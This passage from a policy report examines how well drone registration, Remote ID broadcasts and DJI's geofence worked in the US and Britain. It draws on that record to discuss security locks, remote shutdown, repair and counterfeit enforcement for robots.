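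Several hobbyists sued, and on 19 May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the registration rule for model aircraft because a 2012 law barred the FAA from making any rules about them. Congress restored the requirement that December in its annual defence bill. For the almost seven months in between, the rule applied to commercial operators but not to the much larger group of people who flew for fun.

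The duty to register a drone falls on its owner rather than its maker, so the reach formula needs a small adjustment. Here, c is the share of drones that the rule covers, p is the share of those whose owners register them, and k is the share of registrations that stay up to date. The court ruling cut c to zero for hobbyists. Even today c is below 1, because owners who fly only for fun don't have to register drones of 250 grams or less, and makers sell popular camera drones that weigh just under that limit.

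### What the 2020 review found

In 2018 Congress ordered a review by the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises government agencies. The Academy finished it in May 2020, and the full text accompanies the FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021).

The registry had passed 1.5 million registrations by March 2020, but nobody at the FAA was tracking how many owners had failed to register. The Academy worked out an estimate from the FAA's own forecasts:

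1. Hobbyists held about 1.1 million registrations, and forecasters thought they owned 40% more drones than that, a gap of 440,000.
2. The forecasters put half of the gap down to people who owned several drones under one number, which is legal.
3. They put another 25 to 50% of the gap down to owners who had ignored or never heard of the rule. That comes to between 110,000 and 220,000 drones.

The review's headline figure was "as many as 200,000" unregistered drones. The range works out at 6 to 11% of roughly 1.94 million drones in total, so p would have been about 0.9. The true value was probably lower, because the calculation assumes that every commercial operator had registered. In its 2015 rule, the FAA estimated commercial sales at more than 600,000 for 2016 alone, yet the registry held only about 400,000 commercial drones in early 2020. Some of the drones missing from the registry may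 have crashed or never flown.

Many owners hadn't heard about the requirement. Few makers mentioned it on the box or on a slip inside, and online shops often left it out of their listings. The FAA had considered making shops register each drone at the point of sale, which would have brought p close to 1 for new drones, but makers and retailers thought this too burdensome. The makers promised to support registration instead. A later law required them to supply a safety statement with each drone, but the Academy found that the FAA had not enforced this requirement.

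The review also suggested that the FAA look into software locks, which would keep a new drone on the ground until its owner confirmed that they had registered it and passed a test on flight rules. Some makers already had the technology. The FAA declined, replying that a lock would need a new regulation, that it hadn't decided whether to write one, and that makers were free to add locks themselves. The lock would have relied on the owner's word, so a dishonest owner could have got past it by ticking a box. But it would still have reached people who didn't know about the rule, who were a large part of the problem.

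### Why a nearly complete registry identified few pilots

In 2018 the FAA logged 2,428 drone events and obtained information about the operator in only 77, or about 3%, even though about nine in ten drones may have had a registered owner. The main reason is that a drone may be 300 feet up, and its registration number is on a small label that people usually can't read unless they have the drone in their hands. Most of the events were also unconfirmed sightings, and some may have been legal flights or no drone at all.

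Registering the remaining drones would hardly have helped. Registration worked poorly even for the drones it covered, a problem that reach doesn't measure. The Academy compared the drone registry with the federal truck registry, which officials check when drivers pull into roadside weigh stations. Drones have no equivalent checkpoint. Neither do robots, although a robot in a shop or on a pavement is at least close enough for someone to read its label.

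The registry was more useful for warning drone owners than for catching offenders. The FAA used the registry's email addresses to warn owners away from wildfires in California in 2016 and 2018, and from big sporting events such as the Super Bowl. Such warnings can prevent accidents by pilots who mean no harm. According to the review, someone planning a crime could give false details or not register at all, and security was not a main purpose of the system.

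### How many drones are registered now

| Date | Commercial | Recreational | Paper forms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 441,709 | 1,117,900 | Not listed | About 1.56 million |
| March 2022 | 321,370 | 529,820 | 3,504 | 854,694 |
| November 2025 | 453,635 | 371,334 | 12,544 | 837,513 |

The 2022 figures are from the FAA, as reproduced by DroneXL (2022), and the latest are from the FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025). The registry appears to have lost almost half its entries between 2020 and 2022, probably because the FAA changed what it counted. Jonathan Rupprecht, an aviation lawyer who specializes in drones, argues in *American drone registration decline* (2021) that totals published before February 2021 included every drone ever registered and that later ones describe the current fleet. This fits the three-year limit on registrations, since a cumulative total would include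 many that had expired.

The second and third rows are easier to compare. Commercial registrations rose by 41% between them, while recreational ones fell by 30%. Some hobbyists may have stopped flying or switched to drones below the weight limit, and others may have kept flying after their registrations lapsed, which would lower k. New commercial registrations fell from more than 135,000 in 2024 to more than 126,000 in 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA reports lower drone commercial registrations but stronger forecast growth*.

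These counts are hard to turn into a figure for reach because nobody knows how many drones Americans still fly. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA by the university group ASSURE, gives the agency's forecasts for 2025, which ranged from 583,000 to 1.87 million recreational drones. The low forecast works out to 1.6 drones for each of the 371,334 registered hobbyists, and the high one to five. An average of 1.6 is plausible for keen hobbyists, but five would mean either that a great many owners are missing from the registry or that the forecasters counted drones that are now broken.

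The number of people who have passed the FAA's free safety test for hobbyists is weak evidence for the same conclusion. The FAA had recorded 1,226,168 test certificates by November 2025, more than three for every registered hobbyist. But the certificates don't expire, and owners of very light drones have to take the test but don't have to register.

### What Remote ID broadcasts

The FAA proposed Remote ID in December 2019 as a kind of digital number plate, and published the final rule in January 2021. At least once a second, a compliant drone broadcasts an identification number, its position, altitude and speed, the time, and a position for the pilot. The signal uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick it up. It doesn't include the pilot's name. Only the FAA can match the number to an owner in its registry, and it can share the result with the police.

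Pilots can comply in three ways:

| Way to comply | What it broadcasts about the pilot | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fly a drone with Remote ID built in | The position of the controller during the flight | Depends on the maker |
| Attach a separate broadcast module | The take-off point | The owner has to buy it, attach it and register its number |
| Fly without Remote ID at an approved site | Nothing | Only recognized flying clubs and educational institutions can apply for a site |

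A module also identifies itself rather than the drone. An owner can legally move it from one drone to another, which makes it harder to tell which machine someone saw.

The original proposal would also have required drones to send their data over the internet to a service provider, usually through the mobile phone network. Investigators could then have looked up a flight from anywhere, even if no receiver near the drone had picked it up. The FAA dropped this requirement after acknowledging difficulties it hadn't foreseen, according to *Drones* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. Local broadcasting is cheaper, works without a phone signal and has no central system that could fail or be hacked, but the data is lost if no receiver is in range.

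The rule required makers to build Remote ID into new drones from 16 September 2022 and pilots to comply a year later. Four days before the pilots' deadline, the FAA announced that it might not punish violations until after 16 March 2024. It had a backlog of applications for flying sites, and shops didn't have enough modules. The agency had already given makers three extra months to comply. More than four years passed between the proposal and full enforcement, and people bought drones throughout.

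### How many drones have Remote ID

By April 2025, 50% of commercial drone registrations and 31% of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment. These figures, which ASSURE includes, come from the FAA's registration records. The study's sensors couldn't have produced them because they can't detect drones that aren't broadcasting.

| Type of registration | Total | With Remote ID | Of those, built in | Of those, separate module |
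|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 415,095 | 207,665 (50%) | 81% | 19% |
| Recreational | 456,169 | 139,166 (31%) | 76% | 24% |

Overall, about 40% of registrations listed Remote ID equipment a year after enforcement began. The share of drones that actually broadcast could be higher, because some owners have not added their broadcasting drone's number to their registration. ASSURE considers it highly likely that the records lag behind the equipment in use. The share could also be lower, because the records leave out unregistered drones, and a hobbyist with one modern drone and three old ones may appear as a single registration with Remote ID.

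For the maker's duty, the main loss is in c, because the requirement to build in Remote ID doesn't cover drones produced before September 2022. Owners of those drones were supposed to add modules, but only about 72,000 registrations listed one. Software updates can add Remote ID to some older drones at much lower cost. DJI updated several older models this way, and the university researchers' sensors picked up drones such as the Mavic 2 Pro, which went on sale in 2018. An update works only if the drone already has a suitable radio and the owner installs it.

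### Farm drones without a factory signal

Some newer drones also reach buyers without Remote ID, which lowers p. In December 2025, Rupprecht Law searched one of the FAA's two drone registries for products from DJI, XAG, EA Vision and Talos. Every approved Remote ID serial number begins with a manufacturer code, so the firm could check whether each registered serial number had the right form.

It found 7,459 drones from the four makers. For 4,630 of them, the serial number didn't match a factory-fitted Remote ID system. Their owners should have registered a separate module, but only 18 (about 0.4%) had. The other 4,612 drones, 61.83% of the total, appeared not to comply.

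This percentage shouldn't be applied to American drones in general. Rupprecht chose the four makers because he deals with them every day, and much of that work involves crop-spraying drones. He searched only the older registry, which issues the same kind of number that aeroplanes carry, not the website most drone owners use. EA Vision had no approved Remote ID system, so all its drones failed the first check. Some owners may also have fitted a Remote ID module but mistakenly entered the drone's own serial number on the form. Their drones would be broadcasting even though the paperwork is wrong.

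The figure of 18 is still striking, because most of these owners run businesses and have a strong reason to stay in good standing with the FAA. Rupprecht Law suggests that many of them don't know there is a problem and assume the manufacturer took care of it. The firm recommends that the FAA refuse to approve a model for spraying until Remote ID is built in, so that officials would check a few models instead of thousands of owners. The same approach would suit robots, because requiring buyers to install a missing safety part will probably achieve very little.

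### What receivers can pick up

ASSURE used Remote ID to measure drone traffic and recorded more than 6,300 flights from November 2023 to November 2024. The researchers placed six receivers in Indiana (two each in Indianapolis and nearby Fishers, and one each in Columbus and Terre Haute) and one in Daytona Beach, Florida. They chose the sites partly for convenience, because permission for large airports was hard to get, and they warn against applying the results to the whole country.

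Two-thirds of the messages came from drones within a mile of a receiver, and more than 99.5% from within ten miles. These figures don't establish the receivers' range, because the team never flew a drone at a known distance to test whether they would detect it. More drones may have flown near the receivers than far from them. The equipment supplier estimates a range of about 3 nautical miles in towns and 7 in the countryside, depending on buildings, hills and interference.

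This difference in range greatly affects cost. A receiver that works reliably within one mile covers about 3 square miles, so a city of 300 square miles would need about 95 of them, and more in practice because the circles have to overlap to avoid gaps. With a range of 3 nautical miles, about eight could cover the same area, before allowing for overlap. The study found no combined national network of receivers, so most broadcasts probably go unrecorded.

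Drone makers can partly control the range of the Remote ID signal, but the rule doesn't set a minimum range or signal strength. Makers themselves declare to the FAA that their products comply, so a drone can be declared compliant even if its signal is hard to receive. The ASSURE researchers found fairly wide differences in how makers implemented Remote ID, and they knew of no formal audit of how well it performs. Some drones sent as many as 16 messages a second, when the rule requires one. A standard for robot IDs should state the distance at which a receiver must be able to read the signal, and someone other than the maker should test whether products meet it.

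Receivers like these can't measure k, the share of drones on which factory-fitted Remote ID still works in use, because they can't detect a drone whose owner has switched off the signal. To measure k, researchers would have to compare Remote ID detections with those from radar, cameras or another kind of sensor in the same place.

In the data, about half of the activity by drones that broadcast Remote ID took place below 400 feet and within a tenth of a nautical mile (roughly 185 metres) of the pilot, so an officer who can see the drone will often be close to the person flying it. About a third of the drones of known weight were in the lightest class, up to 250 grams. Many of those would be exempt from both registration and Remote ID when flown for fun, which suggests that some makers include the signal where the law may not require it.

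Broadcasting an identity didn't stop some pilots from flying too high. Around 14% of the messages came from drones above 400 feet, the usual legal limit. Some of those pilots may have had permission, and the limit is higher for commercial flights close to a tall building. Even so, a pilot who expects nobody to listen has little reason to fly differently because the drone is transmitting.

Remote ID can still help regulators when it doesn't identify anyone. ASSURE compared flights near airports with the permissions the FAA had granted, and suggested that some pilots may be flying there without authorization. Unmanned Airspace quotes a later traffic study's description of the data as "a scalable tool" for understanding how people use drones. Even if it never led to an arrest, a similar record of where robots work and how often they fail would help regulators decide which rules they need.

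### Whether the police could use it

GAO examined police use of Remote ID between July 2022 and June 2024, and interviewed 23 police and drone-industry groups. Local, state and tribal police forces knew little about Remote ID. The FAA had produced videos and guides to help them run their own drones, but nothing on how to use Remote ID in an investigation. One force told the auditors that Remote ID could help it protect the public, but that officers didn't know how to use the technology.

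Officers who did pick up a signal still had to ask the FAA for the owner's name. In January 2024 the agency had 25 agents nationwide to handle such requests, who also worked on drug smuggling by air. They typically replied within 48 hours, while half of hobbyists' flights last ten minutes or less, according to an FAA survey cited by ASSURE. All seven police forces that discussed the matter with GAO said relying on an agent would significantly delay their response.

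An officer can sometimes find a pilot without knowing their name, though, because a drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts the controller's position. Someone with a phone and the right app could walk over to the pilot while the drone was still in the air. The slow registry was less of an obstacle to this than the lack of training and receivers. Police need the registry when the pilot has already left, or when they want to know whether the same person has caused trouble before.

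These gaps compound. Suppose that 40% of drones broadcast, as the registration records suggest, and that police receivers are within range of 10% of flights, which is an invented figure. If the two are unrelated, police could trace only 4% of flights. Doubling either the share of drones that broadcast or the share of flights within range would raise this to 8%. Governments tend to concentrate on broadcasting because they can require it by law, while receiver coverage needs funding every year.

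The situation has since improved. According to GAO's record of how agencies have responded to its recommendations, the FAA showed in January 2026 that it had built a system that lets authorized users look up a drone's registration and flight permissions. Parts of the Department of Homeland Security can use it, but the Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, opted out. At a police conference in March 2026, the FAA demonstrated an app that shows registration data for drones flying nearby. Homeland Security was also developing an app for police, with a target date of August 2025, but GAO still listed the related recommendation as open in 2026.

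A working lookup system arrived five years after the final rule. The FAA was writing rules for makers and pilots throughout that time, but the people who were supposed to read the signal had no tools and barely knew it existed. A government that requires identity signals from robots would do better to have the readers and the lookup system ready before the first such robots go on sale.

### Fines

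The FAA has rarely fined drone operators. It told Congress in 2021 that it generally advises unregistered pilots and reserves fines for serious cases, such as flying near other aircraft, over crowds or in restricted areas. From October 2014 to December 2019, its 740 drone investigations led to 609 counselling sessions. It imposed 67 civil penalties in that time, or about 13 a year. The country has close to 2 million drones, so that is one penalty a year for every 150,000 drones.

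The Academy expected Remote ID to produce many more cases and worried that the FAA wouldn't have enough staff to handle them. It recommended testing the enforcement system against low, medium and high caseloads, but the FAA thought this unnecessary. The early figures show no sign of a large increase. In 2024 the FAA announced $341,413 in proposed penalties against 27 people for flights between October 2022 and June 2024, which is about 15 people a year and roughly $12,600 each. The announcement may not have included every case, and most of the period fell before the FAA began to enforce Remote ID, so these figures aren't enough to tell whether Remote ID leads to more fines.

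Individual fines can be large. Congress raised the maximum to $75,000 per violation in 2024. Dorenkamp (2026), in *Ag drone boom brings increased oversight and potentially costly fines*, reports that a farm-drone company in the Pacific Northwest faces a federal fine of nearly $290,000. The figure comes from the head of Hylio, an American drone maker, not the FAA. The threat of a fine this large could persuade a spraying business to check its paperwork, but a hobbyist who knows that the FAA rarely fines anyone has much less to worry about.

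Rare fines would matter less if most owners followed the rules anyway, and the 2020 estimate suggests that most did register. Fear of fines was presumably not the reason. With one penalty a year for every 150,000 drones and an average fine of $12,600, the expected fine is about 8 cents per drone per year, while registration costs $5 every three years. People seem to register because it is cheap and quick and because they want to obey the law, so the requirement works well only for careful owners.

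### Cases in which authorities found the pilot

Authorities find and prosecute drone pilots, but a prosecution alone isn't evidence that registration or Remote ID worked. *Drone Pilot Pleads Guilty To Flying Near Charlotte Airport* (Ryan, 2026) describes a drone launched from a public observation park between two active runways. Anyone in the park could have seen who was flying it.

The 2026 World Cup led to drone seizures and arrests across the United States. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) reports charges against a 26-year-old Texan who was trying to film a church in Houston. Remote ID is most likely to help at events like this, because security teams concentrate equipment and trained staff in one place. Federal officials had already told GAO that they knew how to use Remote ID to track drone operators at a major sporting event.

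A case in Boston comes closer to the intended use of Remote ID. In December 2024, police there arrested two men after a drone flew dangerously close to Logan Airport. The police said an officer had used monitoring technology to find the drone's location, its flight history and the position of its operators. Remote ID broadcasts the positions of both the drone and the pilot, but some detection systems extract them from the drone's control signal instead.

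Remote ID can also provide evidence after an accident. In February 2024 ASSURE's receivers recorded the path and altitude of a drone that hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis. An investigator can take the drone's identification number from such a recording and ask the FAA who registered it. If the owner never registered the drone, the investigator can at best trace the number to the maker and perhaps to the shop that sold it.

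After more than ten years of registration, there is little evidence that registration and Remote ID help trace pilots. The existing evidence favours Remote ID in places where police already have receivers. Neither system is much help against a careful criminal, who can build a drone without a transmitter, cover the antenna or register under a false name. Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID may help them pick out unregistered drones, but police would need another kind of sensor to detect a drone that isn't broadcasting.

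### How Britain compares

Britain made drone registration compulsory in November 2019, almost four years after the United States, and asked more of users. The Academy's comparison lists a fee of £9, a fine of up to £1,000 for breaking the rules, and a compulsory test, which the United States didn't yet require. Because the test is part of registration, everyone who registers has at least seen the basic rules. The test doesn't reach people who never register, so Britain has the same weakness in p.

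Britain's best-known drone incident happened before registration began. In December 2018, reports of drones closed Gatwick Airport and disrupted travel for about 140,000 passengers. Police never charged anyone. A registry would probably not have helped them, because they had no drone to read a number from, and someone willing to close an airport is unlikely to register with correct details.

Britain has also been slower to require Remote ID, but since January 2026 its Civil Aviation Authority has required registration for most camera drones from 100 grams, well below the American limit of 250 grams. Remote ID became compulsory at the same time for most new drones that carry a British safety class mark. Owners of older and home-built camera drones have until January 2028 to find a module, and American experience suggests that many of them won't buy one unless somebody checks.

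## Factory-set limits and software locks

Factory-set limits work by default and stay in place unless the owner removes them, unlike registration and separate Remote ID modules, which require the owner to act. The best-known factory-set limit is the geofence that DJI put on its drones for more than a decade.

### How DJI's geofence worked

DJI introduced the geofence in 2013 to keep its drones away from airports. After someone crashed a drone on the White House grounds, the company added more zones in 2015 and 2016, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. The software compared the drone's satellite position with a map. According to Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, a drone inside a restricted zone couldn't take off, one that reached the edge of a zone stopped there, and one already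 flying inside a zone had to land. Pilots with permission to fly could ask DJI to unlock the zone.

The system's effectiveness depended on how well its map marked dangerous areas. DJI originally drew circles around airports. According to *Study finds drones flying into danger*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, these circles blocked some harmless flights and left other areas underprotected. In 2018 DJI added bow-tie shapes that cover the approaches to runways.

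No law required the geofence, so its reach depended on DJI's market share. In ASSURE's 2023–24 recordings, DJI made 86.3% of the 2,524 drones with a readable serial number. ASSURE suspects this overstates DJI's share because the company adopted Remote ID early. Even so, one company's voluntary decision probably covered most consumer drones in the United States. A similar decision would reach fewer new drones today, because the country has stopped approving new DJI models.

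The best evidence that the geofence worked comes from researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, who monitored drones around Daytona Beach's airport in 2018. They detected far fewer flights in zones where the geofence blocked flying, but found that warnings alone did little. The geofence may not explain the whole difference, because the blocked zones were closest to the runways, where sensible pilots stay away anyway. The researchers also detected flights inside blocked zones that they couldn't explain.

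### What the height cap stopped

DJI also limits how high its drones can climb. According to ASSURE, the default maximum in one of DJI's flight apps is 1,640 feet (500 metres), about four times the usual legal limit of 400 feet. Of the 6,037 flights with altitude data, 77.5% never went above 400 feet. ASSURE found that the other 22.5% went above 400 feet but stayed below DJI's cap.

The altitudes suggest that the cap stopped some pilots from climbing higher. Only about 10 flights peaked in each 50-foot band between 1,400 and 1,600 feet, but 51 peaked between 1,600 and 1,650 feet, and just one went higher. If pilots had lost interest in climbing, the numbers wouldn't have jumped at the cap. The excess of about 40 flights is 3% of those that went above 400 feet. The cap therefore prevented the most extreme climbs but had no effect on most violations. A 400-foot cap would have prevented many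 more violations, but it would also have blocked lawful flights, such as inspections of tall towers.

These figures leave out drones that weren't broadcasting Remote ID, and an owner who removes the cap may turn off that signal too. Seyfferth (2026), in *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt*, reports on a pirated copy of DJI's app that does both. So the drones most likely to exceed the cap are also the most likely to be missing from the data. DJI says that when it detects an altered app, it disables the app unless the user agrees to install the official version. However, an app that never connects to DJI may escape detection.

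### Why DJI ended hard geofencing

On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced its American no-fly zones with warnings on most of its drones. According to DJI (2025), pilots now get an alert near controlled airspace and decide whether to continue. The company had begun making the same change in Britain and parts of the EU a year earlier. Owners received the American change as an update to their flight app, and this update system made the geofence easy to remove as well as to improve.

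DJI argues that regulators hold the pilot responsible for where a drone flies and never required geofencing. Its zones also didn't always match the FAA's maps. A pilot could get immediate, automated permission from the FAA, then have to wait while someone at DJI reviewed a separate request to unlock the drone. That delay was a serious problem for fire and police departments. DJI also says the geofence was always an educational tool, but this is hard to accept because the software could prevent take-off.

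Some critics suspected retaliation. Moore notes in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the announcement came ten days after the US Commerce Department moved towards banning DJI drones. DJI denied any political motive, and the earlier European change supports its account.

No FAA rule required DJI to keep the geofence, and the agency had earlier declined to require a registration lock. In an Associated Press report carried by The Independent, experts urged the FAA to consider requiring every manufacturer to use geofencing. To fix the problems DJI described, such a rule would need to make drones use the FAA's own map and unlock automatically when the FAA approves a flight.

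### Whether incursions increased afterwards

ASSURE predicted that ending the geofence would lead to more flights in restricted areas, but its data stopped in November 2024. The FAA's counts of drone sightings near airports cover the period since then:

| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | About 327 | 411 | 320 |
| April to June | Not available | 617 | 601 |
| July to September | Not available | 532 | Not available |
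| October to December | Not available | 304 | Not available |

Most of these figures come from Magill (2026), *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*. The count for early 2025 comes from *Q3 2025 UAS Trends* (2025), published by Airspace Watch, an anonymous website. The site reports a rise of about 26% from the year before, which implies roughly 327 sightings in early 2024.

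Sightings rose in the quarter when DJI made the change, but a year later they had fallen below the 2024 level. The rise could have other causes, such as heavy news coverage of supposed drones over New Jersey in late 2024, which made people more likely to report lights in the sky. Many reports are also wrong. In June 2026 an airline pilot reported hitting a drone near New York's JFK airport, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft.

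Other records have similar problems. AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* (2026) says the share of crop-spraying operators who reported an unsafe encounter with a drone rose from 16% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. But the share had already risen from 11% in 2023, and DJI's zones mostly protected places such as airports and prisons, not fields. Commercial UAV News' *Why DJI's Decision to Stop Geofencing Hurts the NFL* cites a drone-detection company that counted more than 12,600 drones in no-fly zones around events in 2024, when the geofence was still in place, up 8% from 2023.

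The rise in drone sightings over wildfires in 2025 is hard to attribute to DJI ending its geofence. DVIDS's *Busy airspace* (2026) gives 218 sightings over active fires that year, compared with 125 over seven years, but 184 of the 218 were at the Los Angeles fires, which began before the geofence ended. A drone hit a firefighting aircraft there on 9 January, four days before DJI's change. Moore adds that the aircraft may have been outside the restricted area at the time.

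The available evidence can't show whether ending the geofence caused more incursions. A better test would be to put receivers back at ASSURE's original sites and compare incursions there before and after the change. ASSURE has planned a follow-on study that could do this.

### Owners who set out to remove limits

Soldiers on both sides of the war in Ukraine have flown consumer drones with altered software, and workshops there build large numbers of drones from parts that never had factory limits. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) describes a Russian drone that chose its own target and killed three civilians at a petrol station in July. The drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer also found in many robots, and a geofence in DJI's software could not have stopped it.

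Armies have engineers and strong reasons to remove limits, so their experience is weak evidence about ordinary owners. But only one person needs the skill to alter an app. Even if breaking a limit this way takes an expert weeks, other owners can then install the altered version, perhaps in ten minutes.

### How stronger locks work

A geofence would be harder to use on ground robots. Satellite positioning works poorly indoors, and a robot may have good reasons to be inside a hospital or a school. Limits on speed and force transfer better. A robot maker can protect such limits, and the model itself, with several kinds of lock:

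| Lock | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware (a device's built-in software) | The software came from the maker and nobody has altered it | Whether the software is safe |
| Secure start-up | Every program that loads at start-up has a valid signature | Whether models loaded later are approved, unless the maker extends the check to them |
| Weights encrypted to one chip | A copy of the stored file is useless on another chip | Whether someone has copied the weights from a running robot's memory |
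| Attestation | A genuine chip started with approved software | Which body the chip is controlling |
| Remote disabling | The order to stop came from an authorized person | Whether an offline robot will ever receive it |

To sign firmware, the maker calculates a short fingerprint of the software, called a hash, and signs the hash with a secret key. The robot has a matching public key that can check the signature but can't create a new one. If someone changes even one character of the software, the hash changes and the check fails. Secure start-up repeats this check in a chain, beginning with a small program that the owner can't rewrite.

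Attestation lets a remote server check what software a robot started with. Suppose a developer wants to provide its newest planning model only to robots with a working speed limit. The server sends the robot a random number r. The robot's security chip combines r with h, the hash of the software that started on the robot, and returns the signature Sign(r, h; k), where k is a secret key that stays inside the chip. The server verifies the signature and checks that h is on its list of approved software. Because r is different each time, the owner can't reuse an old signature. But h describes only the software at start-up, so the server may not detect an attacker who takes over the robot later.

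A maker can disable a robot remotely by ordering it to stop or by refusing to renew its licence. A stolen robot kept offline won't receive the order, but its licence will still expire. A 30-day licence would let the thief use the robot for up to a month. A one-day licence would stop the thief sooner, but a network failure over a weekend could then stop every robot in a hospital.

### What happens on a clone with another computer

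All of these locks depend on a computer that performs the checks. Someone who replaces a robot's original computer with an ordinary PC removes both the checks and the software that would obey an order to stop. A clone maker doesn't have to install either. It could also use secure start-up with its own keys, and the robot would run whatever software the clone maker had approved, including a copied policy.

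The locks can still make a clone less capable. If the weights are encrypted, the clone maker has to extract them from a working robot or use another model, though open-weight robot models make the second option easy. A developer can also use attestation to refuse hosted services to unapproved robots. The owner of one genuine robot might share its access with several clones, so the server should limit each robot's usage.

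A maker could go further and build joints that accept commands only from the robot's original computer. Someone who replaced the computer would then have to replace or reprogram the electronics in every joint, and a humanoid may have more than 20 joints. This would make misuse more expensive, but also honest repairs. A fixed force limit inside each joint's controller would be simpler. It would work with any computer, but would not work on a clone with different joints.

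### Which robots and computers have these locks

Nvidia's Jetson computers support secure start-up and encrypted storage, but the robot's manufacturer has to turn these features on and chooses the keys. DroneXL describes the Jetson in the Russian drone as unencrypted. Encryption could have made the drone harder for Ukrainian investigators to study, so a feature that protects a robot company's model can also protect a weapon maker's secrets. Many ordinary PCs contain a security chip that can perform attestation too, but attestation is useful only if someone sets up a server to check the results.

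Security varies widely among robot makers. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) compares six robot-dog platforms and describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as a widely accepted benchmark for security. It attributes the differences partly to cost and to whether a robot is meant for company fleets or consumers. One maker had published no details of its robot's encryption or key management, and no outside audit was available, so a buyer couldn't judge the robot's locks. Regulators could require makers to state which locks a robot has, whether they are on by default, and how long the maker will provide security updates.

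### Remote control as a target

A channel that lets a maker stop or update its robots can let an attacker do the same. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes a Unitree humanoid model that used the same login credentials on every unit. One of its connections did not verify the server's identity, so an attacker might have been able to intercept and change commands. An AI system found these weaknesses on its own, which suggests that breaking weak locks will require less human skill over time.

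Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that Unitree's G1 sent sensor and status data to remote servers every five minutes without telling its operator. They also partly undid the robot's encryption, which relied on a fixed layer. Mayoral-Vilches works for a company that sells robot security, so he has an interest in publicizing such problems. But the three researchers also called the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which makes the findings more worrying for the rest of the industry.

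The robot-dog survey describes the G1's flaws as directly relevant to Unitree's Go2 and B2 because the robots share much of their software. Unitree sold almost 39,000 humanoids and robot dogs from 2023 to 2025. If one shared secret protected a remote stop command for all of them, anyone who stole it could disable every robot. A humanoid that suddenly loses power falls over, so a mass shutdown could injure people.

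Outside testing helps but can miss flaws. Drones Magazin's *DJI Releases Findings of the Most Comprehensive Independent Security Assessment* reproduces a DJI press release about a test run from October 2025 to March 2026. Among other attacks, the testers tried to break the locks in DJI's apps, and they reported no critical or high-risk findings. In August 2026, INCIBE-CERT's *CVE-2026-78306*, a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, described a high-severity flaw in DJI drones that could let someone nearby access the flight controls.

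A maker can reduce the danger by giving each robot its own key and requiring two employees to approve any order that affects many robots. It can also send such orders to a few robots at a time, so staff can notice a mistake before it spreads. The stop command should make a walking robot sit down before cutting the power, and the command shouldn't be able to raise a speed or force limit.

### Repair, research and the FTDI episode

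Locks can also stop people from repairing robots they own. If each joint works only with its original computer, a repair shop can't use parts from a broken robot without the maker's help. Unitree already doesn't sell spare legs and motors for the Go2 directly. Owners may lose a working robot when its maker closes. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was shutting down and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, would stop working without the company's servers. Embodied later released software that let owners run a replacement server.

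Researchers need to install their own control policies and examine the maker's software. The people who found Unitree's security flaws needed access to its robots' internal systems, and stricter locks might have kept them out without stopping a well-funded attacker. A maker could offer an unlocked research mode that keeps the force limits in the joint controllers active. Makers should also give outsiders a safe way to report flaws.

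Disabling copied hardware can go badly, as the Scottish chip company FTDI showed in 2014. FTDI makes chips that connect other electronics to a computer's USB port, and counterfeiters had sold large numbers of fakes that worked with FTDI's driver, the software that lets a computer use the chip. That autumn, Windows Update delivered a new driver that changed the stored identification number on certain counterfeit chips to zero, and computers stopped recognizing them normally.

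Many of the people affected didn't know they owned a counterfeit, because another company had put the chip inside a product they bought. After protests, FTDI withdrew the driver within days. Technically skilled owners could restore the number, but others were left with equipment that appeared broken. In 2016 FTDI tried a driver that left the number alone but added a warning to the data that the chip wasn't genuine. This could still disrupt a device that expected different data.

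FTDI could disable counterfeit chips because they depended on its driver. A robot maker could do the same to a counterfeit or rebranded robot that used its app or servers, but not to a clone with its own software. The maker might also disable a robot while it was carrying something heavy or helping a patient. Unless the robot poses an immediate danger, the maker should warn the owner, explain how to check the parts, and withhold new services before disabling anything.

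## Enforcement against counterfeit electronics

FTDI acted against counterfeit chips that were already inside other people's equipment. Most enforcement happens earlier, when a buyer picks a supplier, a shipment reaches the border or a seller posts a listing. The US military is a useful first case because it has test laboratories, contract lawyers and criminal investigators that a family buying a robot lacks.

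### How fakes got into military aircraft

By the late 2000s, 39% of the 387 companies and defence organizations surveyed by the US Commerce Department had encountered counterfeit parts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Counterfeit Military Parts?*. Incidents involving electronics rose from 3,868 in 2005 to about 9,356 in 2008, though closer checking may explain some of the increase.

The Senate Armed Services Committee then examined the supply chain for 2009 and 2010 and found 1,800 suspected cases of counterfeiting, covering more than a million parts, according to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012). The committee traced 100 of the cases through their suppliers and found that 70% of the suspect parts came from China. Companies and agencies filed only 271 reports in those two years with GIDEP, the database that government and industry use to warn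 each other about bad parts. Even if every report matched a different one of the 1,800 cases, about 85% of the cases would have been missing from the database.

One counterfeit chip ended up in the ice detector of a Boeing P-8A, a Navy patrol aircraft. The detector failed in December 2009, and Boeing found that the chip had fallen out of its socket and was rattling inside. BAE Systems had supplied the detector and bought the chips from a Californian test laboratory. The laboratory had bought them from a Florida distributor, which had bought them from an affiliate of a Hong Kong company and wired the money to Shenzhen. Boeing didn't notify the Navy until August 2011. Seven detectors with suspect chips were also installed on commercial 737s.

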